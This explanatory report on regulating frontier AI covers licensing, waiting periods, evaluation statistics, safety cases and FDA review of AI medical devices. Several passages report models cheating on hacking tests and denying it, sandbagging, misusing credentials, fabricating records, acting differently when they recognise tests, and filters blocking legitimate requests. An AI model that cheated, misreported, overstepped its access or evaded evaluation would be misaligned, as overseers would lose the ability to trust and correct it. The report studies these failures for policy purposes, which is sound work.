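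During training, the regulator would monitor the process and list the requirements that the model must meet before deployment. The company would plan experiments to show that the model meets each requirement. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card, somewhat like a drug label. The card would state the conditions under which the company may deploy the model and the safety measures the company must maintain afterwards.

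*Certified Safe* identifies five problems with carrying this out:

1. A company might deploy a model without permission, for example inside its own offices.
2. The regulator needs a list of requirements that is specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready.
3. Somebody has to invent experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.
4. A compute threshold may not filter out models that are safe.
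5. The process could burden American developers and slow innovation.

The events of 2026 bear on two of these problems. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model can hurt outsiders before it is deployed, so a regulator has to worry about permitted tests as well as forbidden use. *Certified Safe* warned that a compute threshold would include too many models, but Anthropic's figures show that it can also include too few. Writing requirements and inventing experiments are harder problems, which more money or inspectors alone would not solve.

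Before training, the regulator would have no model to test and would be judging a plan, a forecast and security measures. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly during training. It recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints (versions saved during training) to find out how predictable the progress is. An early gate is therefore good for checking security but cannot replace later tests.

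### Amodei's outline and the waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, 2026. He rejects a general pause but wants obligations that begin well before release. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A frontier company would have to assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

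This default is weaker than the one in *Certified Safe*. Under Amodei's wording, the government may block a release, but the company does not clearly have to wait for approval. American drug law had a similar default from 1938 to 1962. Much would depend on whether a statute let a company release a model before testing was finished.

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After a company finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*. Amodei also wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds that no company may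 pass without matching improvements in safety. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

The waiting period would be much easier to write into law than a safety standard, because nobody would have to agree on what "safe" means. It would also give testers time with a model before its effects compound. But unless the government stepped in, the company could go ahead on day 91 whatever the tests had found.

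Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the group assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is generous. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object to the power to block individual models because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model could become. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

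Enforcement is also harder inside a company than at the point of sale, where anyone can see that a product has appeared. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that the company alone decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. The same research might make a model both more reliable and more capable, so whether it counts as safety work will often be a matter of opinion. An evaluator inside the company could at least check records of what staff used the model for, if the law guaranteed access to them.

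## What evidence could show that a model is safe enough to release?

An agency that reviews a model before training, internal use or release needs evidence strong enough to justify approval or refusal. For a drug, that evidence comes mainly from controlled trials, which measure the drug's effect in a defined group of patients by comparison with a control group. Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 heart failure patients to its new drug or a placebo, 1,000 to each. Over a year, 150 patients on the placebo and 110 on the drug are hospitalized. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. Because the patients were assigned at random, the drug is by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

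A model evaluation usually establishes less than a drug trial. It shows how one version of a model, with particular settings and tools, responded to particular tasks. Most evaluations have no control group, and their tasks are rarely a random sample of what users will ask. According to Anthropic's advice on testing, summarized in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, results can also change with small design choices, such as the order of the answer options or the use of open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

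The closest thing to a clinical trial is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group of people the model, leave a control group with ordinary sources such as web search, and compare how well the two groups do. But if the danger is a biological weapon, the volunteers have to work on a harmless substitute, and the result may not hold for people whose skills differ from theirs.

### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

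A capability test measures what a model can do, preferably with its safeguards off. A high score does not necessarily stop a release. In an assessment quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, and that it released the model with stronger safeguards. The case for release therefore depended on those safeguards.

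Low scores are harder to interpret, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores can also be too high, because a model that reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut may look more skilled than it is. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on hacking tests in which it ran five leading models 475 times each. All five broke the rules in some runs, roughly one in ten, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable, because they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

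A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the model despite its filters and training. A tendency test measures what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it ignores a warning or hides a mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to study tendencies: fixed sets of tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. In the audits, AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and others that fabricated records without telling the user.

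An agency would need all of these tests for a capable model, because good filters against misuse don't stop a coding agent from deleting a customer's files. If a model is clearly too weak to cause serious harm, the agency can worry less about its safeguards and tendencies.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a tester runs a model n times on one kind of task and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

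(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By the same rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 265 million miles to meet Tutt's standard.

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model used ten million times a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

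| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out the higher figure. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

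Drug trials have the same limit. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. But a drug reaches patients gradually and through doctors, while a hosted model can reach millions of people on its first day.

A developer can use software to ask a model millions of short questions, but collecting 30 million runs without a failure is much harder when the model is an agent that works for hours on each task. The results must also be graded, and if the grading software misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

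How many failures are acceptable depends on the harm. Ten thousand clumsy answers a day might be acceptable in a chatbot, but that many deleted databases would not be, and even one failure a day is far too many if the failure is helping someone with a biological weapon. A pass mark based on test runs without failures is therefore most useful for common, moderate harms.

The formula also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 ideas, and the model responds the same way to every version of an idea. The tester then has only 100 independent runs, and the bound is 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

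### Why attackers change the calculation

Unlike ordinary users, attackers search for prompts that make a model fail. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of finding nothing. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, even without learning anything from the refusals.

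Real attackers learn from refusals, and they can repeat and share whatever works. Once someone has published a working prompt, the model may fail for nearly everyone who uses it, even if the average failure rate in testing was low. Each failure makes the next one more likely, so the uses are no longer independent.

A better measure of safeguards is the effort it takes to defeat them. In its first trends report, published in December 2025, AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested.

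An agency could require a model's safeguards to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert attack, much as standards for safes specify how many minutes a safe must resist an expert with tools. The figure would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers, and it would be out of date once somebody found a better method. It would also be more informative for a hosted model, where the provider can notice repeated attempts and close the account, than for downloaded weights, where an attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

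### When a model recognizes the test

Drug trials usually don't tell patients whether they are taking the drug or the placebo, because expectations can affect how patients feel and what they report. For a similar reason, evaluators want tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, but such tests are becoming harder to build. In 96% of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). This does not show that the model then behaved differently. The result comes from a wider project by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

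The best evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test comes from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. The paper compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working. The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. In 57% to 84% of test cases, and 5% to 24% of real ones, the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were in a test.

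The difference seems to depend on what the models took the test to be for. When a model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The study covers only six models from one company, and its test cases match real ones only approximately.

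An informal experiment points to the more familiar worry that a model behaves better when it knows someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The drop may also fit the OpenAI result, because the added line told the model roughly what the test was measuring.

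A test score can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, so an agency could not correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real use, but nobody can measure that gap for a model that has not been used yet. Records from internal deployment or from an earlier model could help if the new model behaves similarly.

Dangerous-capability tests have a worse problem, because a model passes them by scoring low. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges a model could underperform on such a test, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice. The company is making its tests more realistic, partly by building them from records of real internal work. It also plans to keep several parallel arguments for safety, so that its conclusions do not rest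 on behavioral tests alone.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. It sets out a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, the evidence for each one and the assumptions behind them, whereas a pass mark shows whether a product reached a certain score. Operators of British offshore oil and gas platforms have had to submit safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

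For example, a company might claim that its hosted model will not give beginners significant help in making a dangerous pathogen. It could support this claim with an uplift trial, the number of hours experts needed to defeat the filters, and evidence that its staff quickly find and close suspicious accounts. If the company later wanted to publish the weights, the arguments about filters and accounts would no longer apply, so it would need a new safety case.

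Anthropic came close to this format in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether the company's released models might act on their own, against its intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. According to a LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model.

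The August 2026 version is much larger. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it runs to 186 pages and covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" in February to "low", as @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports.

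The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behavior without the company knowing. Four more claims support that one, with evidence that includes experience with earlier models and the results of the company's own alignment tests. The report also argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model were misaligned. It lists reasons the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

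Layers like these can make a strong case out of imperfect evidence. If, for illustration, the chance of severe misalignment were 5%, and the chance that safeguards would fail to contain it were 20%, the chance of both would be 1%. This multiplication works only if the 20% applies to a model that is misaligned. A model capable of hiding its tendencies from testers might also be better at getting past the safeguards, in which case an estimate from tests on well-behaved models would be too low.

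### Why METR agreed with Anthropic but not with its case

On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

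This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A regulator would have good reason to take the reviewers' distinction seriously, because limited capability is a sound reason to release today's model but little evidence that next year's will be safe. An approval based on limited capability would need to expire, or at least lapse when the developer had a substantially more capable model.

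METR had found a similar weakness earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. METR saw a private version of the August report and much other non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

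Reviewers can thus find specific faults in a safety case, which is harder with a single score. But a safety case has no obvious pass mark. The developer chooses the claims and writes the argument, and a reviewer has to notice what is missing. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that the company has considered the relevant threats thoroughly enough, which no experiment can settle. Anthropic also currently sets its own standard of proof. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and Anthropic can change it at any time.

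An agency would probably do best to combine the two approaches. It could fix some tests in advance, so that companies can't choose only the ones they expect to pass, and require a safety case that explains why the results justify release. It could then make the main assumptions of that case conditions of approval. For instance, if the case depends on monitoring every agent's work, the company would lose its approval if it stopped monitoring.

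### Should benefits count?

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would never accept in a headache pill. An AI agency that ignored benefits would favor useless models, because a model that refuses every request would do well on tests of misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a model that declines all conversations about suicide, which could score well on a test that counts refusals yet fail to direct anyone to human help. Ryan reports that the company recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

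Strict safeguards hinder legitimate users even when they work. In a reply quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic's filters on biology questions miss very few dangerous requests but also block many legitimate ones, and that competitors have used this as a selling point. This happens largely because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that a million people a day ask a biology question and ten of them intend harm. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop about ten dangerous questions and 20,000 legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the ten could do and how much the 20,000 people lose.

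Trials for everyday harms could measure benefits too. For example, a trial might compare people who use a medical chatbot with people who use web search, and count both the correct advice and the mistakes in each group. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong might still be an improvement for people who can't see a doctor.

An agency cannot weigh catastrophic harms in this way, so it would have to refuse a dangerous model that lacked effective safeguards, however useful the model was. Benefits could still affect how strict the filters are and who gets access. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In between, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyber defense, which provided some of the benefit with less risk to the public.

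Companies may also argue that a new model adds little risk because a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. Anthropic's policy is to report the overall risk from its models even when the added risk is small, according to thezvi. An agency would need to see both figures, because if it looked only at the added risk, it could approve every company's model in turn while the total risk kept rising.

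## How does the FDA review medical products that contain AI?

The FDA has authorized products that contain AI since 1995. Most are legally medical devices, because software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The rules for devices depend on risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks, and Class III covers products such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill the patient.

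### Three routes to market

Suppose a company wants to sell software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. If a similar product is already on the market, the company can apply for 510(k) clearance. It picks an earlier product, called the predicate, and shows that its own software has the same use and is about as safe and effective, often without a clinical trial.

The first product of its kind has no predicate. If the risk is low or moderate, the company can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA judges the device on its own merits and writes requirements for the new category. Viz.ai took this route in 2018 with software that alerts a specialist when a scan suggests a stroke. The company's evidence included a comparison of the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 existing scans. Rivals could then name Viz.ai's product as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need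 premarket approval, which resembles drug approval more than the other two routes do.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | Target for FDA review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | 90 days |
| De Novo classification | The device is new and its risk is low or moderate | It is safe and effective under the requirements for its new category | 150 days |
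| Premarket approval | The risk is high | It is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | 180 days |

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after an update on September 4, 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The total was 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list, or 96%, had 510(k) clearance, the easiest route through FDA review.

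Clearance is quick partly because reviewers can focus on how a new product differs from its predicate. But small differences can add up. If each new stroke detector is allowed to miss one percentage point more strokes than its predicate, the sixth product in the chain could miss five points more than the first, although no reviewer accepted an increase that large.

### How much evidence the devices had

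Many AI devices reached the market with little published clinical evidence. In a 2024 Nature Medicine paper, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 devices that the FDA had authorized between 1995 and 2022 and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (about 43%). Only 22 devices had been through a randomized trial. The makers of some of the 226 devices may have given the FDA test results that they never published, but doctors deciding whether to use a device can't see those results.

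Branden Lee and colleagues compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records in JAMA Health Forum (2025). Of 950 devices authorized by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial. Most AI devices lack trials, so this does not prove that missing trials caused the recalls. A recall can also be as minor as a software fix. The share of devices with recalls (6%) will probably rise, because many of the devices had been on sale for only a short time.

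### Approving updates in advance

AI software often improves when its maker retrains it on more data. To spare companies a new application each time, the FDA allows a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes certain future updates in its original application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those updates without further review.

In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their risks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency accepted the first plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. One of them covered Caption Health's software, which guides medical staff through a heart ultrasound.

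Suppose a company's software flags bleeding on brain scans. The company's plan might say that it will retrain the software on scans from new types of scanner. After each retraining, the company must test the software on 600 scans, 300 of them showing bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The software passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds it finds is above 90%. It must also raise false alarms on no more than 10% of the healthy scans.

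Suppose the first retrained version finds 285 of the 300 bleeds and raises few false alarms. The lower end of its interval is about 92%, so the company can release it immediately. The second version finds 276, which puts the lower end at about 88%, so the company has to keep selling the old one. If the company later wants the software to detect tumors as well, it needs a new application, because the plan covers only bleeding.

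A plan like this needs a limit on repeated attempts. A version that really finds only 90% of bleeds has about a 2% chance of reaching the pass mark by luck. If the company tested 20 such versions, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 30%, assuming independent results. The FDA could require fresh scans for each test or a record of every attempt.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

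Change control plans suit software with one narrow task, but they are harder to apply to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that they almost certainly would require new powers.

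Commentators disagree about whether the FDA has already authorized a device that uses generative AI. The Medical Futurist counts none as of September 2026, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. Innolitics describes the product as conversational software with a fixed medical protocol inside. These accounts could all be right if the language model only conducts the conversation and fixed rules make the medical decision.

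In 2026 the FDA gave "Breakthrough" status to two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* identifies them as Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Breakthrough status helps a company through development and review but does not permit sale.

#### Risk on two scales

The discussion paper proposes rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples.

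| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Says whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to change an insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Companies could not lower the rating by rewording a device's advice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can direct an action even if it avoids the word "should" or tells the user to talk to a doctor. Reviewers would also look at how a long conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information may end with instructions. They would count unnecessary referrals as failures, so a device could not pass by sending every user to hospital.

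A company cannot yet use the scales to work out what evidence it needs. Covington points out that the FDA has not linked the scales to the three device classes or said how much testing each level of risk requires.

#### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a new process for devices that accept open-ended questions. It would resemble the assessment of medical students, who take exams and then work under observation rather than being tested on every patient they might meet.

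In the first stage, benchmarking, the company would choose from ten groups of tests based on the device's use and risk. The tests cover skills such as recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, understanding different accents and answering consistently when a question is reworded. For agents, they also cover whether the software stops for human approval before an irreversible step. The company would set its methods and pass marks beforehand, and graders would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could be a grader if it met the same conditions.

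The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether good test results hold up in practice. Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigor:

1. The company runs the device on records of real patients.
2. The device runs alongside normal care, but staff don't see its answers.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. Researchers carry out a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

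A low-risk device might need only the first or second.

The company would also need something to compare the device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide the outcome, since a device that was right in 90% of cases would fail against a panel that was right in 95% but pass against a median clinician who was right in 85%.

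An exam score is better evidence of a new doctor's competence than of a model's, because most people who know that much medicine can also hold a conversation and notice that a patient is confused. A model may have the knowledge without the other abilities. In 2025 the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said that models could excel at medical board exams but still struggled with the ordinary back-and-forth of a visit, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Models have improved since then, but reviewers would still have to test each ability separately.

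#### Files on the underlying model

Many of these devices will use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, and its maker would remain responsible for it. But the maker may know little about how the developer trained the model or when the developer plans to change it.

The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary, confidential file that the model's developer would send directly to the agency. The file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's promises to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. The FDA has long accepted similar files on drug ingredients. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use.

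The FDA acknowledges in one of its questions that developers have little incentive to disclose such information. A developer with millions of ordinary customers may not care much about a few medical ones, although device makers could favor suppliers that file it.

#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper also asks whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a company monitors its device more closely after release. Companies could periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and look for gradual declines in performance. Innolitics, whose clients would be among those saving money, strongly supports this trade because a premarket study covers one version at one time and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything.

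The trade depends on how well the monitoring works. Suppose a device makes 2,000 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. If clinicians review 1% of the recommendations, they will check 20 a day and take 50 days on average to find the first serious error. By then the device will have made about 100. That may be tolerable if the device deals with poison ivy, but not if it deals with strokes. The FDA would also have to make sure that companies kept their promises, since drug companies have often failed to do the studies they owed after approval.

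### What industry and clinicians want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might otherwise rate similar devices differently. The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries could tempt companies to design devices to avoid a category instead of reducing the risk. It objects to testing for "competency" because the term might suggest that a device has a doctor's general ability, and it prefers tests of specific tasks.

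Clinicians are more concerned about who is held accountable. Provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that still supports responsible innovation.

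Some hospitals build their own AI models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

Binding rules may take years, judging by the FDA's earlier work on AI devices. The agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and Covington notes that the main guidance followed years after that.

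### Utah's staged alternative

Utah has already let AI issue prescriptions, under a program that suspends some state rules for companies testing new services. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot for adults with mild or moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software then chooses from eight creams and gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have severe acne, and it does not cover pills.

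Doctors' oversight loosens as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription afterwards, once a week |
| After 500 | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, and must report how often its software agrees with the doctors. In the company's own tests, the two agreed in more than 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. That figure may make the software look better than it is if the doctors saw its answer before forming their own.

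Utah's first pilot of this kind was riskier. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes how the state let software from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes and depression, with doctors reviewing the first 250 patients. The state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it and that patients were at risk. Utah dropped two drugs from the pilot and continued it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, results from the first five months suggested that the software generally agreed with doctors, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data. Nolla met with the board before starting, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

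The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that AI can meet the standard for practicing medicine alone. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls Utah's approach a flawed playbook. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that legal scholars have also asked whether Doctronic's software needed FDA review as a device and whether federal law requires a licensed human prescriber.

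For acne cream, the stages seem reasonable. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, but the likely side effects are redness and peeling. The same numbers would be far too small for a drug that can kill. The state also can't judge quality from a patient count unless someone examines the results before oversight loosens. Two companies in newer Utah pilots need regulators' written approval before they reduce human review, which is sensible.

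### From medical devices to general-purpose models

Like a drug, a medical device has a stated use that reviewers can test. A general-purpose chatbot has no such use, and the FDA does not regulate it as a device merely because people ask it about their health. Reviewing medical uses makes products sold for medicine safer, but the same model could answer a question about chest pain both in a device that had passed all ten groups of tests and in an ordinary chatbot that the FDA had never reviewed.

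Clearance by similarity would be a poor method for frontier models. It works when a new product does the same job as an old one, but developers build each frontier model to do more than the last. An agency could still use it for small updates and require full tests whenever a model's capabilities rose significantly.

Advance approval of updates would transfer better. For example, an AI agency could let a developer retrain a hosted model to reduce false refusals, as long as the model still passed fixed tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. But retraining a general-purpose model for one purpose can change its behavior elsewhere, so the tests would have to cover much more than the intended change. Hall Render notes that even for medical devices, companies may struggle to specify changes to generative AI in advance.

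The confidential file may be the most useful idea. Regulators of medicine, banking and aviation will all review products built on the same few models, and a single file could spare each of them from assessing a model from scratch. If filing were voluntary, regulators would learn least about the companies with the most to hide, so it would have to be compulsory for the largest developers.

Staged release works for harms that grow with the number of users and that doctors or monitors can notice in time. It would help an agency catch wrong medical answers from a new chatbot, but not stop a malicious person among the first 100 users.

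## What happened when the US government began reviewing models before release?

The US government first tested unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards, but CAISI had no power to stop a release.

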